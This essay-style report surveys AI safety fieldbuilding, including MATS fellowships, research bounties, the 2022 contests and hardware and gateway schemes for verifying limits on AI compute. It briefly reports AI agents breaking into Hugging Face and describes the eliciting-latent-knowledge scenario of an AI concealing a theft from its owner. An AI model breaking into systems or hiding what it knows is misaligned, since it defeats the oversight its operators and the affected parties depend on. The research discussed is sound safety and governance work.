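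The ratings in the unsigned analysis don't clearly support either man. Between summer 2024 and winter 2026, mentors' average rating of fellows was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten in every cohort, and the share they rated as high quality stayed at around 25% to 35%. Fellows could still have improved if mentors came to expect more, or declined if mentors came to expect less, but the ratings don't show the steady rise that Kidd described. His coding scores are also weak evidence if they don't predict how well fellows do.

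Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes said the later group had fewer outstanding people and fewer very weak ones. Most of the later group were worried that AI threatens human survival, but some seemed never to have thought about it.

Kidd and Habryka also want different things from a fellow. Many mentors want someone who can run experiments on a problem the mentor has chosen, while Habryka wants people who understand the danger well enough to choose the problem. A programme could easily get better at finding experimenters while finding fewer people who can choose problems.

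### Whether fellowships favour easy problems

One commenter on Kidd's essay accused MATS of getting rid of nearly all the mentors who worked on the real difficulties of alignment and replacing them with people working on "useless but easy problems". Kidd said the complaint referred to two mentors, and that MATS decided after hearing from its selection committee and former fellows.

The commenter confirmed this and called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered. But they did not accept the committee's advice as an excuse. They thought most of the field has the wrong priorities, so a committee of its respected members will too.

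The figures for winter 2024–25 only partly fit this criticism. Six of the 12 advisers worked on controlling untrusted models or attacking models to find weaknesses, and only one worked on agent foundations. Yet MATS accepted 40% of applicants (6 of 15) to its "agency" track, which includes agent foundations, compared with 44% overall. Interpretability researchers had the lowest acceptance rate, at 29% (7 of 24). But the agency track also covers other subjects, and someone who looked at its five mentors in a later programme thought only two were trying to work out what agency is.

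The timetable may influence the choice of problems more than the committee does. A fellow has 10 to 12 weeks to produce something that will earn an extension and later impress an employer. An experiment on a language model can give a publishable result in that time. Three months spent thinking about the nature of intelligence might lead to better questions but leave the fellow with no result to show an employer.

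One mentor who attended a MATS poster session thought most of the projects were shallow. The mentor's own internship with Owain Evans in 2017 had been mostly sitting and thinking, and it seemed to have helped in the long run. For a recent programme, the mentor chose fellows who would be happy to work the same way. An applicant with no coding skills who had looked for positions like this said they are hard to find.

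Beginners can still learn research from small experiments, and the extension gives most fellows time to try something harder. The criticism matters more for mentors, who decide what dozens of newcomers work on each year. Neglected subjects such as multi-agent safety will attract few fellows if few of their specialists become mentors, however many people apply.

### The case that generalists are scarcer

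Some people think the field has put too much effort into training researchers of any kind. They argue that it has a greater shortage of generalists, who manage programmes, hire staff, organise events and keep an organisation running.

One writer who made this case in 2025 counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and found only three for people who didn't want to do research. The writer also cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who thought leadership, policy expertise and media skills were the most valuable things to recruit for. But the survey covered effective altruism as a whole rather than AI safety specifically. A reader with long experience of hiring also objected that policy expertise and strategy are different from general management, and said they would rather teach a researcher to manage people than hire a manager who couldn't judge technical priorities.

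In 2026 Kairos and Constellation made a stronger version of the argument when they announced a three-month residency for generalists. They estimated that about seven non-research fellowships would train around 300 people that year, compared with 2,000 or more in research. They also said that a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while hundreds may apply for a non-research job and often no more than five meet the core requirements.

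Kairos and Constellation were promoting their own programme, and they based their figures on applicants on experience and what other organisations told them. They said that generalists are harder to find than researchers, but did not claim that generalists do more good.

Zurek agrees that operations jobs are among the hardest to fill, especially senior ones. Organisations want people who are experienced and committed to the cause, but mostly get committed juniors or experienced people who don't share their aims. Zurek warns that much of the evidence is anecdotal and comes from a few sources, notably Kidd, MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. Zurek had been in the field for only four months.

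Kidd described on the podcast a survey in which MATS asked 31 heads of research groups and hiring managers whom they needed. Most wanted researchers who could develop an existing idea through experiments. Groups with roughly 10 to 30 staff most wanted people who could manage researchers and knew enough about research to do it well. Some of these arguments count such managers as generalists and others count them as senior researchers, so the shortages of generalists and senior researchers partly overlap.

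Employers may also have worsened the shortage by insisting that candidates already know AI safety well. Zurek originally wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the field, but a reader pointed out that the environmental and labour movements, among others, have been organising people for decades. Some of their organisers could presumably learn about AI faster than a young researcher could learn to run a large programme.

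The imbalance in training places is the best-supported part of the case for generalists. MATS has started to address it by adding a track for founding organisations and fieldbuilding to its autumn 2026 programme. Fellows on that track will also need mentors, and the people best qualified to mentor them are busy running organisations.

### Kane's proposal for research bounties

Boyd Kane, who was about to start as a MATS fellow, suggested a way to grow without finding more mentors. He objected to programmes rejecting people who could have done useful work, not to low acceptance rates as such. He doubted that fellowships built on regular meetings with a mentor could expand enough to take these people.

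Kane proposed a public website where researchers would post open questions and organisations would offer bounties for answers, which anyone could claim. Newcomers would learn which questions experienced people thought were worth months of work, and a good answer would help them when applying for jobs with whoever had asked the question. He pointed out that open-source software projects already use bounties, as do companies that want outsiders to find security flaws.

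Deciding who has earned the money is difficult because it takes an expert to judge a research paper, whereas a company can often test a software fix in minutes. Kane's most unusual solution was a prediction market, in which people bet on future events.

In a made-up example, a company bets $10,000 that no new paper on a certain question will get 20 citations within a year. A researcher who has written such a paper bets against the company just before releasing it, and wins the company's money if the paper gets the citations. One reader objected that citations go disproportionately to people who already have connections, and that a year is a long time for a newcomer to wait.

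A MATS mentor doubted that bounties would save experts any time. Questions that are both important and precise enough for a bounty are hard to write, and the answers take a long time to check. The mentor expected an hour of mentoring to lead to more research than an hour of setting and judging bounties.

Rough arithmetic supports this. At an hour and a half a week, a mentor spends 18 hours on a fellow over 12 weeks. If a bounty attracts 40 papers and each takes two hours to assess, judging takes 80 hours, enough to mentor four fellows. A mentor can also stop a fellow from wasting two months on a bad idea, whereas a judge discovers the mistake only when the paper arrives. Kane acknowledged the problem and suggested that language models could at least weed out careless entries.

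Prizes also create a financial obstacle for entrants, who are paid only after they have done the work. One reader who wanted to move into alignment research said they would risk nine months on a salary of £40,000 a year with a probable £20,000 bounty at the end, but not nine unpaid months for a probable £60,000, because failure would leave them broke. Someone would therefore still have to decide which unproven people to pay in advance, and grantmakers already struggle to find time for that.

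### Two contests from 2022

Two AI safety contests had already tested parts of Kane's idea. In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge". This means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. In the center's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief replaces the diamond and puts a fake picture in front of the camera, the owner sees nothing wrong, but the AI system may know what happened. Entrants had to propose a way to train the system to report the theft.

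The center received 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem or won the $50,000. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The average prize was about $7,800, less than half what a MATS fellow now receives for one winter.

This was a quick and fairly cheap way to collect ideas. Entrants could write a proposal without running an experiment or giving up a job, which avoided most of the income problem. The few people who understood the question well had to judge the proposals. For each one, they looked for a counterexample, a case in which the training would still produce a system that misled its owner.

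The center kept working on the problem after the contest. Later in 2022 it began looking for ways to detect when a model gives a familiar answer for unfamiliar internal reasons, as the system in the vault might when the camera shows a fake diamond. Its own staff did this research, and the prizes did not fund further work by the winners.

Entries to the Inverse Scaling Prize, which Ethan Perez and other researchers launched in June 2022, were easier to test. Language models usually improve as they get bigger, but entrants had to find tasks on which bigger models did worse. Such tasks might reveal a flaw in how developers train the models. The organisers could run each task on models of several sizes and see whether the scores fell, but they still needed reviewers to judge whether the task mattered.

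The contest's organisers had $250,000 to give away, including a grand prize of $100,000. They received more than 80 entries over two rounds. They awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each and no grand or second prizes, so they spent $55,000, just over a fifth of the money. Unlike people running a fellowship, contest organisers can keep most of their budget if the results disappoint.

The organisers and winners published the 11 tasks together in 2023, so the contest produced usable research. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried the tasks on larger models and found that performance kept getting worse with size on only four of them. On six others, it fell at first and then recovered. This changed what the contest's results meant, and discovering it took salaried researchers with access to one of the largest language models of the time.

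## Tools to verify limits on AI development

Naci Cankaya, a researcher affiliated with MATS, helped design a device that would let one country check what another country's data centres are computing. Governments would probably need tools like this if they agreed to limit AI development. Researchers have been calling for them since at least 2023, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on them. By November 2026 there were several detailed proposals but little sign of new money, staff or equipment.

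### Why an agreement needs checking

Two rivals can both want a mutual slowdown but fear slowing down alone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes US Vice-President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether to pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause as well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar problem among companies.

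The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues from the history of nuclear arms control that countries often won't sign an agreement unless they can verify compliance. With current technology, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. Better tools would let them ban one dangerous activity without restricting other activities.

Limits on AI development are difficult to verify because permitted and forbidden projects can use identical equipment. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares the problem to uranium enrichment. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer in a different configuration, material for bombs. Under a 1970 treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks which one a country is making.

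Checking also has to be fast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower. The pause can hold if each country gains at least as much from cooperating as it loses by accepting enough monitoring to deter secret work. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later needs less time to reach the frozen frontier.

Suppose a secret project would take 12 months at the start of a pause, and the compute available to a cheat doubles every year. A project started after one year would take six months, and one started after two years would take three. If the other country needs three months to notice and respond, the agreement stops deterring cheating after two years. In one of Gan's own examples, cooperation is possible until month 18.9. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, but slow inspections shorten any pause.

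### Chips that record or restrict their own use

Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a system for enforcing rules on large training runs. It starts with the chips:

1. The chipmaker builds chips that run only firmware (built-in control software) that it has approved with a digital signature.
2. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the AI model in its memory. The owner can't predict the moment and swap in a fake.
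3. The firmware turns the copy into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Anyone given the original data can confirm that it matches, but nobody can work out the data from the hash.
4. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a trusted server. If it uses a server, it can't resume work until the server replies.
5. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners, check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
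6. The owner has to show which training run produced each hash.

In a stricter version, the chip would also run only code that a trusted server had approved. Nvidia has used a similar firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its chips.

Inspectors could catch a large training run by checking a sample of chips, because the run uses many chips and finding one of them is enough. Shavit imagined a world with 10 million advanced chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Catching a run about 13 times as large would take about a thirteenth as many checks.

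The system would miss some chips and some kinds of work. Buyers already owned hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Scientists use the same chips for jobs such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish these jobs from AI training in firmware, so some chips would have to be exempt. He also excluded small training runs, because policing them would mean monitoring people's personal computers.

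That last gap matters for the 2026 letter, which concerns automated AI research. A limit on large training runs would catch a company that trains one enormous model, but it could miss thousands of small experiments that together lead to a better one.

### Checking what a data centre computed

Inspectors who find a hash still need to check whether the owner's explanation of it is true. In Shavit's plan, the developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors rerun a few stretches between saved copies and check whether they get nearly the same model. They do this on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the developer's secrets never leave it.

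The check has to tolerate small differences, because training runs with identical setups gradually diverge. A developer could exploit that tolerance to cheat, and other researchers had already defeated an earlier scheme of this kind. Shavit left a reliable version as an open problem. He suggested, among other things, requiring developers to commit to their data and settings before they know which moments the chips will record.

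Cankaya and colleagues collect their evidence from the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world:

1. Everything entering or leaving passes through a gateway device. Guards or sensors make sure there is no other connection.
2. The device evens out the timing of messages and replaces values in their headers that could carry a secret code. Some of these values must stay unpredictable for security, so the two sides generate them together in a way that neither controls.
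3. The device hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the inspectors. The operator keeps the contents, and can watch the line to confirm that only hashes leave.
4. Inspectors later choose some hashes and ask for the matching data, which the operator loads into a secure facility. The inspectors never see it directly.
5. The facility repeats the declared computation, checks that the results match, and checks whether the work was allowed.

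Spot checks are enough here too. If an operator has falsified one record in 1,000, each random check has a 99.9% chance of missing the fraud. The chance that 3,200 checks all miss it is about 4% (0.999^3200), so inspectors would catch the operator about 96% of the time, however many records there were.

The gateway stops people from removing the results of secret work from the building, but it doesn't directly stop the work itself. It also can't detect undeclared data centres. Cankaya and colleagues leave the last step to others, and repeating an AI system's computations exactly is still difficult. They expect a demonstration device to cost roughly a few months' pay for a few engineers, plus fairly cheap parts.

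### From one paper to about 50 people

Shavit's paper was a good call for research by the standards of this field. He divided the problem into tasks for chipmakers, AI companies, governments and researchers. For example, companies could practise chip inspections with nonprofits long before any treaty existed. But he had no money to offer, and nobody was responsible for getting the tasks done.

Much of the response to calls for verification tools was more calls for them. Scher and Thiergart published a long agenda in 2024, and groups led by Harack and Baker each published another in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred measures. There is less public information about which grants, if any, followed each agenda.

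The agendas did help direct some work. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device to meet two of the sub-goals in Baker's agenda, and presented the design at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Besides MATS, their affiliations include the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab and SaferAI, a nonprofit.

IFP says barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, and calls even that number optimistic. By Arb Research's estimate, at least as many work on sparse coding, a single method in interpretability. Still, it should be possible to recruit from neighbouring fields. In May 2026 two nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, held a workshop on verification in San Francisco, and *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers came. Their fields included cryptography, hardware security and machine learning.

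Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of AI companies. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage and more than 30 co-authors proposed four levels of audit, the highest of which would be reliable enough for a treaty. AVERI advocates such audits rather than building the equipment they would require.

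A lack of money was probably not the main obstacle by then, at least for a small team. That May, Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* listed projects that Coefficient Giving thought someone needed to start, including technology for verifying agreements. The foundation could easily have paid for the device that Cankaya and colleagues described.

### Whether funders have ignored the cryptographers

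Shavit's 2023 paper borrowed the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Inspectors can deter such an adversary by making cheating likely enough to be discovered, without having to make it impossible. *Industrializing a small field* complained that AI safety funders had apparently never approached either cryptographer.

The complaint is much weaker if it is about cryptographers in general. In a footnote, the essayist names three who have grants from the UK's Alignment Project: Vaikuntanathan, Zamir and Guruswami. Most of their funded work is on other subjects, such as hidden backdoors in AI models, but one of Vaikuntanathan's grants is explicitly for verification. The fund's largest grants were £1 million, so the verification grant can't have paid for a big team.

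Funders had also begun to meet people with the right skills. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists Ari Juels, a cryptographer at Cornell Tech, and Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving among its speakers. One aim of the event was to introduce researchers to funders, which is the sort of direct contact the essayist wanted, though it doesn't guarantee a grant.

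Aumann and Lindell may not be the most useful people to recruit. Verification researchers borrowed their description of an adversary, but the remaining problems have as much to do with chips, cables and repeating computations as with cryptography. A funder might do better to recruit a group that already breaks into hardware professionally.

The essayist was also reviewing materials for a "FASR program" at the time, but doesn't spell out the name or say who runs or funds it. It may be one of the small residency programmes the essayist later criticises, but the mention alone is not evidence that verification work had funding or staff.

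### The letter from AI companies' employees

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause.

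The first signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later passed 1,300.

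Anthropic and OpenAI were cautious in their endorsements. Anthropic said its research pointed to the need for verification tools. In the text that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI hoped "to contribute to work led by the U.S. government" but named no budget, staff or deadline. Each company could offer data-centre space or engineers for tests without waiting for a treaty.

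As a call for research, the letter is vague even about what "pacing" means. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes it to mean controlling when developers reach a given level of AI ability. IFP proposes that the government identify the most dangerous kinds of automated research, set thresholds, and encourage companies that pass a threshold to move people and compute elsewhere. These definitions could require different measurements, so researchers can't build the right tool until someone chooses a definition.

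### Proposals and budgets since July

The obvious US agency to do this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the Commerce Department. It is small, with a 2026 budget of $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress that July would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the center needed closer to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment to provide it.

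The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also has limited influence. In April the White House removed its new head after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The UK's AI Security Institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

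IFP responded to the letter in August with the most complete plan for follow-through. It proposes that CAISI receive at least $84 million a year and lead an AI Verification Consortium with industry. The consortium would choose what to verify, give grants, arrange access to chips and eventually build a fully verifiable data centre. It would also address hardware costs that small research groups can't afford, since one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions.

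The consortium would also run prize competitions. In the most ambitious one, each team would get a small cluster and a research budget, and the teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. This format would suit verification better than the essay-style contests of 2022 because other competitors would do much of the judging.

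By the start of December, there was no public sign that anyone had set up the consortium. The newest proposals came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for research, safety and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research depends on this, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Audited figures would also have shown how much compute OpenAI's Superalignment team received.

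Eight days later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed adding a cap on the share of compute a company uses to make its AI more capable. In the paper's illustration, that share is 64%, while 19% goes to serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year. That start date was only about six weeks away, and the audits the cap depended on were still a proposal.

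| Effort | Date | What there was to show |
|---|---|---|
| AVERI | January 2026 | $7.5 million raised, 14 staff planned |
| UK grant to Vaikuntanathan | February 2026 | A grant of at most £1 million |
| Gateway by Cankaya and colleagues | June 2026 | A design and a rough cost estimate |
| Bill to fund CAISI | July 2026 | $20 million a year proposed for all its work |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements | July 2026 | Public statements |
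| IFP's consortium | August 2026 | A proposal |
| Audited compute reports | November 2026 | A proposal |

All the money in the table that was actually raised or awarded came before the letter. Some work may be happening privately, particularly at intelligence agencies, which would have no reason to announce it.

Democrats won large majorities in Congress in November, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Wiblin's count in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. President Trump strongly opposes pacing and binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A research budget is probably easier to pass than a limit on companies, because Congress can include it in a larger bill that the president needs.

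### Governments as customers, chipmakers as suppliers

A tool for verifying a treaty has no use until rival governments want it and both trust it, whereas an AI company can adopt a better training method as soon as it sees the benefit. IFP therefore considers developing verification tools too far from any commercial market for industry to do alone. It cites Project Vela, in which the Pentagon's research agency paid for ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

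IFP allows for the possibility that philanthropists could start without the government. But they can't decide which limits the US would want in a treaty, they have less power than the government to make competing AI companies work together, and they can't speak for China. IFP suggests using the US government's AI talks with China to prepare verification measures jointly, which would help because Chinese officials are unlikely to welcome a sealed American device in their data centres.

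Cankaya and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by designing a gateway that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. They cite a survey that found no single reliable way to prove that a chip is free of hidden sabotage by a very capable opponent. Their approach also needs less help from chipmakers, because operators could add gateways to existing data centres, though the operators would still have to agree.

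Chips that report on themselves need the manufacturer's cooperation from the start, since only the manufacturer can build in the security features and sign the firmware. Shavit thought chipmakers had their own reasons to do some of this, because customers want to protect expensive models from theft. Nvidia and AMD had already agreed to use a published security design that outsiders can inspect. The day before the letter appeared, Nvidia announced a coalition to develop AI safety and cybersecurity tools, but CNA does not mention verification among the coalition's aims.

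A law could require cooperation for a reason unrelated to slowing AI down. Congressman Bill Foster has proposed requiring chips to verify their location to prevent smuggling, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026). These chips wouldn't report what they compute, but manufacturers and inspectors would get some practice with hardware that reports to an outside party.

Some people may still refuse to help because of what governments could do with the tools. A chip that runs only approved code could enforce a treaty, but could also let a government decide which AI research its citizens may do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that verification methods could be misused, and that published research could show cheats how to avoid detection.

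## What other research fields show about directing scientists to a problem

Work on verification will need cryptographers and hardware engineers who now study something else. Medical funders have tried for decades to move scientists between subjects, and *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much this costs. The cost is high enough to explain why research calls often attract people already doing similar work.

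### The price of a new subject

Scientists choose their own topics for most grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The agency also holds one-off competitions on narrower subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and each usually awards $2 million to $3 million. NIH staff told Myers that some of these competitions begin with requests from Congress, while others fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. The competitions that fill gaps are a good comparison for AI safety, because the funder wants research that scientists have not volunteered to do.

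Myers worked out the price from scientists' decisions about whether to apply:

1. A computer program scores how similar each competition's topic is to each scientist's earlier papers.
2. Myers checks which of roughly 140,000 potential applicants entered each competition. Of more than 20 million pairs of a scientist and a competition, about one in 1,800 led to an application.
3. He estimates how much the money and the similarity each affected the decision.
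4. He allows for competition, because a large sum also attracts rivals. He predicts every scientist's chance of applying and adds these up to get the number of rivals an applicant should expect.
5. He compares the two effects to find how much extra money makes up for a given loss of similarity.

The similarity score depends on the topics two texts share and gives more weight to rare ones. Other things being equal, a topic found in one paper in 10,000 adds 100 times as much to the score as a topic found in one paper in 100. Two papers therefore count as close if they are about the same obscure virus, but not if they only both mention "cells".

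The NIH would have to offer about four times as much money to move a scientist one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, away from their past work. In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a closer next project than most scientists choose, while testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. Most outsiders would struggle to tell these two projects apart, but the scientist would need four times the expected funding to find the DNA vaccine project as attractive as the dengue one.

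An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year, which implies a rise from about $333,000 to $1.33 million a year. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary for general readers, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, more than any common NIH grant provides.

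These sums are expected values, meaning the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A one-in-eight chance of $1 million is worth $125,000, and a one-in-two chance is worth $500,000. A funder can therefore quadruple the incentive by accepting half of applicants instead of an eighth, without making any grant bigger.

AI safety competitions have offered much less. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition awarded $6.5 million and drew almost 300 applicants, which works out to about $22,000 per application. The figure for the UK's Alignment Project is at most £34,000. If scientists in these fields behave even roughly like those Myers studied, few would have changed their research much for these amounts, and the people most willing to apply would have been those who could propose something close to their existing work. One would expect funding at this level to attract relabelled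 work, which Open Philanthropy worried about after the 2015 competition.

The NIH also paid less than it would take to get most scientists to change topics. Its targeted grants were about 9% larger in their first year than comparable ordinary ones, or 22% larger when Myers compared grants to the same scientist. Most scientists stayed close to what they knew. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, scientists' decisions to apply depended much more on similarity to their earlier work than on the money on offer.

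The exact exchange rate between similarity and money is uncertain, but the basic result does not depend on a precise figure. In most versions of the calculation that allow for competition, one standard deviation of similarity had between three and six times the effect of one standard deviation of money. Myers also had to assume that scientists form sensible expectations about their rivals, which is open to doubt.

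### What the money bought

Targeted funding can be worthwhile even when switching costs are high. Myers found that the competitions attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output may more than cover the additional cost. He isolated the effect of the money by comparing proposals of equal quality whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

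Switching to a new problem should be easier in some ways in AI. One piece of biomedical equipment can easily cost more than $100,000, whereas a machine-learning researcher who starts testing models for deception can keep the same computers and much of the same code. But AI companies pay salaries that few medical researchers could command. A psychologist or cryptographer who moves into AI safety may find years of specialised training of little use, which is closer to the change Myers studied. Students have less to give up, which is one advantage of fellowships, but they also need more supervision.

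Myers could find no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Funders nearly always expect papers from the start. A grant that paid an experienced researcher's salary for a year to learn a new field, with no promised results, would address the difficulty of switching more directly than another themed competition. It would be easy to abuse, though, so the funder would have to choose people carefully.

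Scientists respond to prestige as well as grants. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, compared topics whose researchers had won prizes with similar topics that had no prize. The prizewinning topics gained 37% more newcomers over the following five to ten years, and differences in funding did not explain the gap. The prizes may not have caused the growth, since prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow. Even so, an AI safety prize from a respected machine-learning society might persuade academics to enter the field when a grant from an unfamiliar nonprofit would not.

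Established researchers can also keep others out without meaning to. *Toward a more scientific science* (2018) describes how, after a leading scientist dies, people from outside the subfield begin to publish in it, and their papers are unusually likely to become highly cited. AI safety has fewer such barriers because it is young, but a few people already choose many of its mentors and grants.

### One hundred questions about biodiversity

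A published list of priorities is a much cheaper way to influence scientists than a grant. In 2008, conservation scientists and practitioners held a workshop and agreed on 100 questions whose answers would do most to protect the world's biodiversity. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) reports how much attention each question had received.

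They had 222 people each rate ten randomly chosen questions for relevance. They then searched for review articles published since 2009 and judged nearly 7,000 by title and abstract. Review articles summarise other research, so their numbers are only a rough measure of effort, but in a preliminary check they closely followed the numbers of ordinary papers.

The average question had about 53 relevant reviews. The more relevant questions had received somewhat more effort, but the correlation was 0.29, so relevance accounted for only about 8% of the variation in effort. Jucker and colleagues identified 21 "knowledge gaps", questions in the upper half for relevance and the lower half for effort. If relevance and effort had been unrelated, about 25 of the 100 questions would have fallen into that group by chance.

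Even this weak relationship may not mean that researchers chose their subjects well. People gave higher ratings to subjects they knew, and it is easier to get to know a subject with many papers. Freshwater conservation was rated highly relevant but had received little attention, while climate change was rated highly relevant and had received a lot. We can't tell from the ratings whether researchers took up climate change because it was important, or whether it seemed important because so many people worked on it. Surveys of AI safety specialists have the same weakness.

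By July 2016, 229 papers had cited the list, and 70 of them did so to justify research on one of its topics. Another 104 cited it to support a general statement that biodiversity matters. Some of the 70 might have appeared without the list, and nobody had followed a comparison group of questions that the workshop rejected.

Ten years is also a long time to wait for such a check in AI safety, where emergent misalignment became a busy research topic in about a year. A funder would do better to record who is already working on each problem when it publishes a list, and to check again six months or a year later.

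### What patients asked for and what funders paid for

Medicine has more experience with priority lists than conservation does. The James Lind Alliance, set up in Britain in 2003, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to collect unanswered questions about a subject, usually a health condition, and agree on a top ten. More than 150 of these exercises have published priorities, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*.

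The Alliance's founders were responding to an old mismatch. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* cites a 2000 report on arthritis of the knee. Patients and clinicians wanted better studies of physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping with the condition, but most published treatment studies were about drugs.

The most detailed recent follow-up concerns childhood cancer. In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance…*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) matched 452 British research grants from January 2020 to July 2025, worth £113 million in total, to 23 priorities. Eighteen of the priorities (78%) had at least one grant, though one of those had only a single grant of £56,186.

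The first priority, finding effective and kinder treatments, was an aim of 365 studies worth £94.2 million. Its wording is so broad that almost any research on a cancer drug would fit, and about 85% of these studies were at the pre-clinical stage, before testing in patients. Some grants also predate the final list, so the list can't have prompted them.

Five priorities received nothing, including the children's top priority of making hospital a better place to be, with better food, internet, toys and visiting arrangements. A hospital could improve its food without a research grant, so this gap may be less serious than it looks. The lack of research on how young people move from children's to adult services is harder to excuse.

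Bish and colleagues also describe a meeting at which 16 funders discussed the priorities. The work the funders believed they were funding largely matched the work they thought they should fund. But each funder could be right about its own grants while all of them neglected the same subject, and only a count of grants across funders would reveal this. AI safety could use a similar count, particularly one that recorded each grant's main aim separately from its secondary aims.

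Only 15 of 70 funded studies (21%) addressed any of dialysis patients' ten priorities, according to *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* (2015). None dealt with itching or with access to kidney transplants. The 21% is the share of studies that addressed a priority, whereas the 78% for childhood cancer is the share of priorities that received any funding, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

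### Why the medical priorities stalled

The best explanation of what goes wrong comes from interviews that Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) held with 20 people with knowledge of 25 exercises, reported in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* Nobody reported a researcher changing plans to take up a listed priority, or dropping a subject because it wasn't listed. Researchers mostly used the lists to strengthen the case for studies they already wanted to do. Staley and Crowe had long supported these exercises, so they had little reason to play down the effect.

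Many teams had treated publishing their list of research priorities as the end of the work, and by then they were exhausted and out of money. One person led exercises on both eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection, and saw the cellulitis work lose momentum because no organisation existed to keep pressing for it, whereas a patient society backed the eczema priorities and could do so.

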